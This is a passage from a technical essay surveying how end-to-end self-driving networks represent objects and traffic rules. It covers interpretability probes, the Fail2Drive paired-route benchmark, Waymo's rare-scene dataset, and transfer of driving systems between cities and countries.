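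The team disturbed some examples by shifting the car sideways or turning it in the drawing, then fitting a smooth path from there back to where the human driver had ended up. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the team also added penalties for collisions and leaving the road, to teach the network to avoid outcomes that good drivers almost never demonstrate. To discourage a shortcut like the dashboard lamp, they hid the car's own past motion in half of the examples. Otherwise the network could have learned to stop at a stop sign because the car was already slowing down.

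The researchers then compared versions trained in different ways in closed-loop simulation. The version trained only by imitation could not get past a parked car or recover when they set it off course on a bend. Adding disturbances helped mainly with recovery. The version that combined disturbances with the penalties and ignored the imitation score on some training examples handled both situations.

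In tests that bear more directly on representation, Bansal and colleagues ran the final network through 20 scenes with and without the stop sign in the drawing, and another 20 with and without the other vehicles. The network stopped every time the sign or vehicle was present and drove on every time it was removed. This is good evidence that explicit representations of stop signs and vehicles guided its behaviour. The result for plain imitation is just as useful, because it shows that a network can drive badly even when all the objects are drawn in its input.

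The drawing that ChauffeurNet takes as input includes the speed limit, so it would also have shown the Japanese speed limit change if somebody had updated the map. The car might still not have slowed down, because training might have taught it only to match the speed of human drivers on similar streets, not to use the limit.

### Which pixels moved the steering

PilotNet was given no such drawings, so any representation of objects had to come from training. In 2016 its developers noticed that the activity in its early layers showed the outline of an unpaved road in a picture, although nobody had labelled roads for it. A picture of a forest produced mostly noise in those layers.

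In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's steering. They marked the regions where activity was strong in every layer. The marks fell on lane lines, the lower parts of cars and the grass at the roadside, but largely missed the stripe of a pedestrian crossing. They also covered a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type that was not in the training data as far as the team knew.

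Strong activity doesn't prove that a region influences the steering, so the researchers tested this by shifting parts of 200 images sideways. They shifted only the marked regions, then only the background, then the whole image. Shifting the marked regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

That shows which pixels guided the steering, but not what the network represented them as. On a street without lane lines, the marks fell on parked cars, which Bojarski and colleagues describe as indicating the edge of the road. PilotNet may have treated a row of parked cars and a strip of grass as the same thing, a border to steer along, which was enough for keeping to a lane. Such a grouping illustrates Dreyfus's worry that what a network classes as "the same type" may differ from what we do. The difference would matter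 as soon as one of the parked cars pulled out.

ALVINN's hidden units can be read in a similar way. When all the training roads had the same width, a typical unit responded to a whole road in one, two or three particular positions. When the width varied, a typical unit responded to only the left or the right edge of the road. These units carried information about the road and fed directly into the steering, so they come close to implicit representations in the strict sense. However, they stood for roads or edges, and premise 1 is about objects such as cyclists and cars.

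### Sorting the scene into objects

Hamdan and Güney's *CarFormer* compares ways of presenting traffic to an imitation-trained network. The most interesting input consists of "slots", which are separate bundles of numbers. A first network looks at a moving top-down map and has to rebuild it from 30 slots. Each slot has so little room that the network tends to put one vehicle in each. The designers fix the number of slots, but training determines what they contain, so slots lie between explicit and implicit representations. A second network then learns to drive from the slots.

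The comparison used long routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Each figure is the mean of three runs, shown with the spread between them.

| What the driving network receives | System | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned object slots | CarFormer | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
| Exact position, size, heading and speed of each vehicle | PlanT | 73.4 ± 3.0 |
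| The same exact attributes | CarFormer | 71.5 ± 3.5 |
| The whole map as a picture | ROACH | 55.3 ± 1.4 |
| The whole map as a picture | AIM-BEV | 45.1 ± 1.7 |
| The whole map, compressed into a grid of codes | CarFormer | 17.1 ± 3.8 |

The top three scores are too close to rank, but they are well above the rest. CarFormer scored about four times as high with input sorted into objects as it did with a whole map, where it failed mainly by committing infractions. But ROACH, which learned by trial and error, scored 55 with a whole map, so some of CarFormer's trouble probably came from compressing the map. A network that receives a picture may also sort it into objects internally.

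The most persuasive evidence that the slots guided the driving is that the car hit things it did not represent. With only seven slots, the score was 48, and most of the infractions involved motorbikes and bicycles, which cover so few points on the map that the first network often gave them no slot. When Hamdan and Güney drew these small vehicles larger, the score with seven slots rose to 63.

This counts in favour of object representations in ordinary traffic and against premise 1 for this system. It is weaker evidence about new situations, because the routes did not change one thing at a time, as those in the Fail2Drive benchmark do, and every system in the table started from a perfect map supplied by the simulator. A real car would first have to work out the map from camera images.

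### How a probe works

Recent driving networks have many more parts than ALVINN, and nobody can understand them by looking at each unit's weights. Researchers usually use probes instead, for example to test whether a network encodes the presence of a cyclist ahead.

1. Run the finished network on many scenes without changing it, and store the activity of one layer for each scene as a list of numbers *h*.
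2. Label every scene "cyclist" or "no cyclist".
3. On some of the scenes, find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive when there is a cyclist and negative when there isn't.
4. Check the answers on the remaining scenes, and compare them with those of a probe that receives the raw input.

The probe has to be simple, or it could do the recognising itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) includes this restriction in its definition of a world model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced them in 2016 to study image classifiers. Researchers have since used them to read the state of the board from a network that plays Othello.

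A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a layer might have just two numbers, *h*₁ for how sharply the road bends and *h*₂ for whether there is a cyclist, with the steering set to 0.5 × *h*₁. A probe can read the cyclist from *h*₂ without error, yet *h*₂ has no effect on where the car goes. Changing *h*₂ and watching the steering would reveal this, because the steering does not change.

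ALVINN is a real example of the difference. The weights from its range finder made sense, because a unit associated with a road on the left became more active when there were obstacles on the right. But when Pomerleau replaced the range image with one showing no obstacles, the van drove no worse. The network had learned where obstacles tend to be, but driving on that path didn't require this information.

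### Changing the network from inside

Jeon and colleagues used the probes that predicted where neighbouring vehicles would go to edit their driving models. Adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the network's activity for one neighbouring car changes the square that the probe predicts for that car. In most trials, the researchers changed the prediction to put a neighbour on the path that the model's own car was about to take. In the others, they corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed appropriately in 36 of 59 cases for a behaviour-cloned model, 37 of 58 for one that had learned by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a model that imitates recorded traffic.

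The cloned model chose a new route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for one, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have, possibly because its recordings contained few examples of drivers accelerating to avoid danger. Both counts are based on plans decoded by a second probe, and the experiment did not let the edited network drive.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that uses images from a single camera. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, so that they can discover what a network encodes without deciding beforehand what to look for. Groups of features revealed with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was to go straight, left or right. This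 is to be expected, because the planner receives that instruction as an input.

Their edits to the camera image are more informative. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. The car's past motion and its route instruction stayed the same, so the edits must have caused these changes. The researchers then directly boosted the features that reacted most to such edits, leaving the picture unchanged. Braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's reaction to an edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

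So the red light affected the plan in that example, but the features explain little of how. Its influence may be spread over many features, or the autoencoder may have divided up the network's activity wrongly. Even a feature that matched red lights perfectly would not show that the network follows a rule, because a network that brakes at red lights out of habit would also need a state that represents them.

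In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found that a planner called GTRS had a problem much like the dashboard lamp. The planner rates many possible paths, with separate ratings for collisions, lane keeping, traffic lights and so on. Features that respond to a car ahead influenced the collision ratings, as they should, and had a stronger influence for paths that would hit the car. They also influenced the traffic light rating. Cars often queue at lights, so a car ahead is a fair clue to a red light in recordings, but it is a poor clue when the light is red and the street is empty.

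They also switched off three features that seemed to lower several ratings. This raised the planner's overall score on a standard benchmark from 0.496 to 0.593, while the original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. With the features off, the planner stayed on the drivable surface more often but made less progress along the route. The features clearly affected the driving, but nobody could say with confidence what they represented. Probes usually have the opposite problem, because they can identify what a network encodes without showing that the network uses it.

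The strongest doubts about object representations come from a study of a larger model. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. They erased objects one at a time from 210 street scenes, filled the gaps with plausible background and measured how far the planned path moved. Erasing a traffic light moved the path by 0.48 metres on average and erasing a car moved it by 0.35 metres, although traffic lights are far smaller in the image. Both figures are consistent with a model that responds to what matters on the road.

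The rankings of objects within a scene fit much less well. Alpamayo draws its paths partly at random, so the team ran everything three times, and only 5.7% of the objects kept their exact rank. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The researchers also found almost no trace of the model's internal activity pointing towards words such as "bus". They conclude that the model encodes the scene's layout and the relations within it rather than a set of labelled objects.

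That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The team fed the model a single still image and blanked out its other cameras, and this unusual input may have made its plans erratic. Random variation in the paths can also easily change how small effects rank. And a network could represent a bus as a large thing that blocks the lane without being close to producing the word "bus". Still, the results make it unlikely that Alpamayo, in these conditions, planned from a list of objects, each with a fixed importance.

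If networks don't reliably use what they encode, an obvious remedy is to give them the facts explicitly. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write a fact sheet for each scene, with entries such as the colour of the light, the distance to the stop line and the gap to the car ahead. They gave these sheets to two learned components attached to an otherwise unchanged planner, and neither detectably benefited. The components may have ignored the sheets because of the sheets' errors. Before a later round of training, the vision-language model missed about a third of the red lights in real images.

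A simple program did better with the same sheets. It rejected any path that contradicted a stated fact, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light, and let the planner choose among the rest. The score on a difficult benchmark rose by 2.4 points, but most of that gain might have come from merely disturbing the planner's choices. A control that altered the same scenes without consulting any facts scored 2.0 points lower than the program, a difference that could have been chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the program's advantage over the control was 3.6 points and statistically significant.

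This favours explicit representations in one respect, because a written check made the car act on the facts when they were right. But the same researchers got a much larger improvement, from 41.2 to 51.8 points, with a learned component that rated possible paths and another that kept successive plans consistent, neither of which used the fact sheet.

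## Fail2Drive: the same route with one thing changed

CarFormer and its rivals drove in the kind of traffic they had trained for. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark published in April, tests how driving systems handle unfamiliar conditions. Each system drives the same stretch of simulated road twice, once in conditions like those of its training and once with a single thing changed, and the benchmark measures how much worse it drives the second time.

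### Two hundred routes in a hundred pairs

Fail2Drive runs in CARLA, the simulator that Hamdan and Güney used. Older CARLA benchmarks test systems on scenarios they have trained on, with the same few objects, so a good score may reflect memory. Gerstenecker and colleagues added new objects, including 17 animals, and laid out 200 routes in 100 pairs across a map of about 100 square kilometres. The routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and destination. The familiar route contains a standard CARLA scenario or an ordinary stretch of road, and the changed route contains one alteration. Developers may pretrain their systems on anything except the benchmark's own scenarios and objects.

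The 17 types of alteration fall into four groups:

- Irrelevant things nearby, such as a construction site in the opposite lane, a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop. The car should simply drive on.
- Unfamiliar obstacles to steer round, such as a car parked at an odd angle.
- Unfamiliar reasons to brake, such as a pig crossing the road instead of a person, or a braking car whose brake lights don't work.
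- Unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or staying behind people who are walking in the lane.

Each system gets two scores. The driving score (DS) of a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction. *Fail2Drive* takes its scoring from an earlier benchmark, Bench2Drive, whose penalties *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, among others. A car that does both and still reaches the end scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The success rate (SR) is the percentage of routes finished without any infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two in their harmonic mean,

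HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR).

A system that commits an infraction on every route gets an HM of zero, however well it drove otherwise, so a fall to zero can make the decline in its driving sound worse than it is.

SimLingo and HiP-AD show why pairing the routes is useful. Their combined scores on the changed routes were similar, at 62.2 and 61.5, but SimLingo had dropped much further, from 80.9 on the familiar routes compared with 72.4 for HiP-AD. An average over hard scenes would hide this because it mixes the effect of novelty with the difficulty of the road and the system's general skill. Pairing keeps the system, road and traffic the same, so most of the difference in scores comes from the change.

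### A construction site without its cones

PlanT 2.0 is a learned planner that drives from a list of objects. The simulator supplies their true positions, so PlanT cannot fail by misreading an image. On one familiar route, it meets a construction site with a large warning sign and traffic cones, steers around it and scores 100. On the changed route, only the sign is left, and PlanT scores 0.

The sign was still in PlanT's input, and the road and traffic had not changed, so the cones had evidently been triggering the manoeuvre. Another pair supports this. With a single mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might stand, PlanT swerved widely although nothing blocked its path, a case similar to Dreyfus's red umbrella.

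An explicit list of objects did not prevent these failures. The standard construction scenario includes both the sign and the cones, so training did little to teach PlanT which of them mattered. More varied construction sites in the training data might fix the fault without any new kind of representation.

Other systems relied on other cues. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, scored only 33 at the standard site and 0 after the researchers removed the warning sign. SimLingo, which uses only a front camera, fell from 76 to 56. These figures are based on few routes, since the 100 pairs are spread over 17 types, or about six per type.

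### Did object lists or language help?

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned systems and one hand-written program, and averaged three runs of each.

| System | What it drives from | Familiar routes (HM) | Changed routes (HM) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
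| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True list of objects | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | True state of the simulator, hand-written rules | 96.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

The learned systems' combined score fell by 16.3% on average, and their success rate by 22.8%. PlanT, which is given a perfect list of objects, lost the most and ended up below TransFuser++, which has to detect objects itself. This counts against the view that explicit objects are what imitation-trained cars lack. The test isn't clean, though, because the systems differ in size, training data and design as well as in how they represent objects, and pairing the routes doesn't control for those differences. Systems that scored low on the original routes also had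 less score to lose.

The systems with language models did no better as a group. Orion's performance dropped the least of the seven, but it was modest to begin with, and SimLingo's dropped nearly as much as PlanT's. SimLingo writes a commentary on its driving. When pedestrians were walking in its lane, the commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist, and SimLingo crashed in 87% of these cases.

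In several scenes, a system's driving did not match its representation of the road. At one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but planned to continue at full speed. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often reported oddly parked cars as sitting at the usual angle, yet sometimes got past them. In some scenes the representation was missing, as when TransFuser++ put no box around a large obstacle that was clearly visible in its own laser data. A missing representation can explain only this last kind of failure.

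The hand-written program lost almost nothing, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios, to check that each was solvable. Its result therefore doesn't show that explicit rules cope with new situations. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) later tested the same program with a vending machine jutting into the lane. The program hit the machine in every run, although there was always room to pass. Its rules failed outside the cases that its programmers had planned for, much as PlanT's habits did. The program still has one real advantage, because an engineer who knows what has changed can add the new behaviour without collecting any recordings.

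*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) gives better support to explicit checks, because it compares the same driving networks with and without them. It adds a layer of software around a finished network. A separate detector lists what is in the scene, and a rule-based program rejects any path that would, for example, hit something or leave the road. If no path passes, a vision-language model picks from a set of basic manoeuvres, such as reversing or edging round an obstacle, and the program checks the resulting path. The layer raised the scores of all three networks tested on both kinds of route, and their driving scores rose more on the changed routes. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared.

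It is hard to say how much of this the rules achieved, because the layer also included detectors that the researchers had trained for pedestrians and stationary obstacles. Learned systems had also improved by then without such a layer. *AutoAgent0* lists a camera-only system, BevAD, that scored 74.9 on the changed routes, about 12% below its score on the unchanged routes but higher than all seven of the original learned systems.

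### New objects and new behaviour

To compare the four groups of changes, Gerstenecker and colleagues concentrated on the four learned systems that drove the familiar routes reliably. For the weaker systems, a small change in score can be a large percentage. UniAD's score for steering round unfamiliar obstacles, for example, rose by 84%, but only from about 7 points to 13.

| Type of change | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Mean |
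|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant things nearby | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Unfamiliar reason to brake | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer round | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

The models' braking generalized fairly well to new objects, within limits. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which stand on long legs somewhat as people do, than to pigs and crocodiles. Steering around obstacles generalized badly. When the researchers blocked the lane with objects that CARLA's standard scenarios don't use for that purpose, TransFuser++ scored 23 and the other three models scored about 12.

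Novelty accounts for only part of the drop for unfamiliar behaviour. In most of these pairs, the familiar route is an ordinary stretch of road, and the changed route adds an obstacle that the car would have to react to even if it had met it many times. Putting a lorry across an empty road creates a new task, whereas swapping a pedestrian for a pig does not. Even so, the results at blocked roads are poor, given that the car only had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to vanish. PlanT's score fell by 69.5%, although it was given the obstacle's position. One obstacle was a wall with a life-size photograph of a road on it, and SimLingo adjusted its plan to the road in the photograph.

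The driving score can also reward the wrong behaviour when a road is blocked. Bulat and colleagues placed two parked cars closer and closer together until the cars blocked the road completely. In one run with the road blocked, a system called BridgeDrive forced its way past and scored 54.5, while another, TFv6, stopped correctly and scored 39.1. The success rate in Fail2Drive's combined score reduces this problem, because a run with any collision doesn't count as a success. Bulat and colleagues prefer a measure that gives equal weight to passing cleanly when there is room and stopping when there isn't. A system that always stops scores 0.5 on that measure. Across their driving tests, the best learned system scored 0.60 and the hand-written program scored 0.74.

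It is uncertain how far these results apply to cars on real roads. The systems tested are research systems that learned most of their driving in CARLA, a simulator where the standard parked car is always in the same position and pedestrians appear only when a scenario needs them. A network trained on such data may fail because the data are too narrow, whatever form its representations take. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer directly, but they do call robustness in CARLA a necessary condition for robustness on the road. Even that seems too strong, since a car trained on real streets might fail in the simulator because of its graphics and still cope with a real pig.

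### From city streets to the motorway

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, May 2026) seems to contradict Fail2Drive. The team trained a planner on about 35 hours of simulated driving in the streets and roundabouts of Parma, then tested it, without further training, on motorways and in parts of the city that were not in its training data.

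Like ChauffeurNet, the planner receives a top-down drawing that shows other road users and their speeds, the drivable surface with its speed limit, the intended route, and the places where the car may have to stop. A method called flow matching turns this drawing into controls. The network starts with a blank sequence of accelerations and steering curves and adjusts it in ten small steps, each in a direction learned in training, until it resembles what a good driver would do. The car carries out only the first control and then plans again, 20 times a second.

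| Closed-loop result | Familiar kinds of scene (400 drives) | New kinds of scene (100 drives) |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with a collision | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Drives entirely on the drivable surface | 93.75% | 98% |
| Average share of route completed | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The planner did slightly better in the new scenes, though the difference in collisions is small enough to be chance. Ceresini and colleagues attribute the improvement to motorways having no sharp turns and fewer complicated encounters. They also saw the car struggle to stay centred in its lane at high speed. The new scenes were easier as well as unfamiliar, and nobody can separate the effects of the two without paired routes that differ in only one thing.

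The comparison with PlanT is still useful because neither planner has to detect objects itself. The Parma planner receives a drawing that shows a motorway as a wider, straighter arrangement of the same shapes as a street and leaves out almost all the other visual differences. The missing cones, by contrast, were a change in the list of objects that PlanT receives. An explicit format seems to protect a planner much better against changes in what the format leaves out than against changes in what it includes.

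### Rare scenes on real roads

Waymo's dataset WOD-E2E uses recordings of real driving instead of simulated scenes. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E* that Waymo searched its driving logs for unusual events, using hand-written criteria and a language model, and that people then removed the ordinary ones. That left 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a public contest based on the dataset, mentions construction zones during marathons and pedestrians falling off scooters.

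A system receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a simple route instruction, and must predict a good path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for the same moment. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. The system's path earns

*s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0),

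where *s* is the score of a rated path and *d* is the distance from it, as a multiple of the distance allowed. At higher speeds the path may be 4 metres too far ahead or behind after three seconds, but only 1 metre too far to the side. A path 20% outside the limit around a perfect one earns 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The best match among the three paths counts, and no prediction gets less than 4.

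The best published score rose from 7.99 in 2025 to 8.135 in October 2026. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the later score, using Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to the NVIDIA model that planned around a tennis racket. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning before it plans, and Seo and Joa added a controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path. *NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 8.13 for the human drivers in the recordings, although on a different part of the dataset.

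Either the best systems now plan about as well as people in rare situations, or the score doesn't measure the difference. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give reason to suspect the score. They compared planned paths with what the human driver did in 151 of the scenes and looked for added danger. They found it in 65% of paths from their own version of Poutine, the system behind the 2025 record, and in 51% of paths from RAP, another strong system. Even among the paths with the highest ratings, 40% added danger. These percentages probably overstate the danger, because the annotators were told to count possible future risks as well as immediate ones, but the individual examples are harder to dismiss. In one scene, the human gave way to a cyclist and the planned path did not, yet the path scored a perfect 10.

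WOD-E2E is also an open-loop test, meaning the model's plans are scored but never driven. Such a test can favour the version of a model that crashes more, as Seo and Joa's experiments in a different simulator show. Removing Alpamayo's written reasoning brought its plans about 3% closer to the recorded drives. But when the model drove, removing the reasoning reduced the scenes it passed from 252 to 243 out of 300 and raised the collisions it caused from 13 to 21. The difference in passes is small.

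The dataset also doesn't pair each rare scene with a familiar version of it. If a system plans badly at a junction with a flock of birds, the birds may be the cause, or the system may handle that kind of junction badly even without them.

### The rules stay the same

Fail2Drive tests unfamiliar objects and new combinations, but none of its 17 alterations changes a traffic rule. Two of them do involve existing rules. One tests whether a system still applies a rule when parts of the stop signs are covered with snow or stickers. Three of the four stronger systems drove as before, while SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of cases because it stopped too far from the line. The other tests whether a system copes with a driver who breaks a rule. An ordinary car takes the test car's right of way, whereas on the familiar route an emergency vehicle does this. SimLingo and PlanT collided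 more often, apparently because only emergency vehicles had done this in their training.

The other two designs don't change the law either. Waymo's raters judged legality by the rules in force when the cars made the recordings. The Parma planner had speed limits in its drawing, but on the motorway a higher limit came with faster traffic, so the results can't show whether the planner responded to the limit or to the other cars' speed.

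Fail2Drive's method would work very well for testing a changed rule. The test could use a pair of empty routes that differ only in the speed limit given to the car. Benchmarks of traffic law come closer to such a test, as does a study that moved planners between Boston and Singapore, where people drive on opposite sides of the road.

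## Moving to a country with different traffic rules

Moving a driving system to another country comes closest to a real test of changed rules, because its recordings do not reflect the local laws. This test is less controlled than the Japanese speed limit, because the signs, buildings and other drivers change along with the law. Some of these differences make driving harder, but others reveal the local rule. In Singapore, for example, the car can detect that other drivers keep to the left.

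A self-driving car can adapt to different traffic rules in several ways. Engineers may retrain it on local recordings, or someone may give it the new rule as a sentence, a map entry or a line of code. It may also have already learned both customs and choose between them based on what it sees. If it succeeds because it was retrained, that is little evidence that it follows rules.

### From Boston to Singapore

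In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained planners in one city and tested them in another without further training. The first planner, LAW, turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. In training, it also learns to predict how its own internal features will change as the car moves. The recordings cover 2.1 hours of driving in Boston and 1.7 in Singapore. The open-loop test measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's, and how often the car would have hit something by following it.

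The researchers kept the planner and replaced its image encoder, the part that turns pixels into features. The standard encoder, Swin, had learned from photographs labelled by people. The others had learned by self-supervision, which means training on unlabelled images, for example by predicting the hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. The table gives the average error in metres and the collision rate for Swin and two versions of I-JEPA, a self-supervised encoder.

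| Image encoder | Boston planner in Boston | Boston planner in Singapore | Singapore planner in Singapore | Singapore planner in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled photographs | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% | 0.87 m, 0.58% | 1.11 m, 0.62% |
| I-JEPA, wide driving images, then fixed | 0.79 m, 0.65% | 0.95 m, 0.49% | 2.50 m, 3.74% | 3.50 m, 6.53% |
| I-JEPA, square driving images, then adjusted | 0.63 m, 0.31% | 3.93 m, 3.22% | 0.73 m, 0.46% | 0.62 m, 0.25% |

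With the Swin encoder, moving a planner trained in Boston to Singapore multiplied its error by almost 10 and its collision rate by 19. Moving a planner trained in Singapore to Boston raised the error by only 28% and the collision rate by 7%. The wide version of I-JEPA nearly eliminated the loss in performance from Boston to Singapore, but it did badly whenever the planner had trained in Singapore, even on Singapore's own streets. The square version transferred well from Singapore to Boston but badly from Boston to Singapore. No encoder in the study did well in both directions.

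There are other reasons to be cautious about the improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run. The paper also gives two different values for the wide I-JEPA planner's error in Boston, 0.79 metres in the main results and 1.38 metres in the supplement. The I-JEPA encoder was trained on a dataset that covers both cities, and Naeinian and colleagues do not say that they left out the test city. The encoder may therefore have been trained on images of Singapore's streets even though the planner was not.

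They suggest that planners trained on right-hand traffic learn patterns that do not fit Singapore. That probably contributes, but the switch of sides is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why transfer was so much worse in one direction. The size of the errors also casts doubt on this explanation. With Swin, the Boston planner's path in Singapore was already 3.55 metres off after one second. A car in city traffic can hardly move that far sideways in a second, so much of the error was probably in how far forward the planner predicted the car would go.

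The study cannot isolate the effect of driving on the other side of the road, because the cities also differ in street layout, appearance, weather and lighting. Mirroring the Boston recordings from left to right would help. The mirrored recordings would show traffic driving on the left with the same streets and buildings, and only the lettering on the signs would look wrong.

The researchers also tested TransFuser, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, in a simulation built from recorded drives in four cities. They class this test as closed-loop. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort. These are the results with a standard image encoder:

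| Trained in | Hours of recordings | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The planner trained in Singapore did no better there than the three trained only on recordings of driving on the right. Training on all four cities raised the Singapore score from 41.0 to 59.9, so about 94 hours of driving on the right seem to have improved the planner's driving on the left. The Singapore test has only 13 scenes, but the result suggests that a shortage of recordings hurt this planner more than the change in driving side did. It also suggests that one network can learn both customs and use the scene to determine which one applies.

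Self-supervision helped less in this test. In a version of TransFuser without the laser scanner, the most consistent self-supervised encoder raised the average score in unfamiliar cities by about 3 to 5 points. With the scanner, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

These planners had no input through which they could be told to keep left, so the study measures how well their learned driving behavior transfers to a country with different traffic rules.

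### Wayve: 500 hours of American driving

Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, promotes its system mainly on how easily it can move to new places. *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes the system as end-to-end, but says it also produces a safety map of how the traffic is developing and identifies safe paths for the car. Wayve's engineers prefer this to hand-written safety rules because it is hard to write rules for very unusual situations. Nissan plans to sell a van with the system in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

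A map of safe paths may include illegal ones, such as a path along an empty bus lane.

Wayve developed its system on British roads and then took it to the United States. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company first tried the model there without any American data. The pass rate in its tests then rose significantly as the company increased the American recordings from 10 to 500 hours. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that the 500 hours took eight weeks to collect and brought the model close to its British performance.

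This is a clear case of adapting by retraining. Five hundred hours is more than most people drive in a year, but it is little for a company that trains on recordings from whole fleets, which counts against the idea that an end-to-end system has to start again in each country. It is hard to tell what the system learned from those hours. American recordings show people driving on the right, but also wider roads, larger vehicles and different traffic lights, and the pass rates don't separate the effects of these differences.

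Wayve's later driving around the world looks more like adapting without retraining. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (Wayve, 2025) describes one model that drove in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days with "zero retraining". By 2026 the number of cities had passed 500, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor.

The model had been trained on data from some of the cities. In slides for Wayve, Simone Fabris separates cities absent from the training data, such as Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan, from cities where partners had supplied a little data, such as Seattle and Vancouver. One group made up 14% of the cities and the other 47%, so fewer than half were completely new, whichever figure applies to them.

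The recordings can also cover a city's traffic rules without including the city itself. People in Minato drive on the left, as in Britain, and by then the model had trained on both sides of the road. The tour is good evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar streets, and perhaps that it can work out from the scene which side to drive on, but it is weaker evidence that the model can follow unfamiliar laws. To show that, Wayve would need to report how often the car broke rules that none of its training countries had.

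### Tesla in China and Queensland

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. It too learned mainly by imitating people, at first mostly Americans. In January 2025, *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that bus lanes were holding up its adaptation to Chinese roads. Bus lanes are difficult because the rules vary by city and many lanes are reserved only at certain times, as *Tesla Rolls Out Full Self-Driving System in China* (zhangxinyue, 2025) explains. The lane looks the same at noon as at rush hour, so the car has to read the hours on the sign and compare them with the current time.

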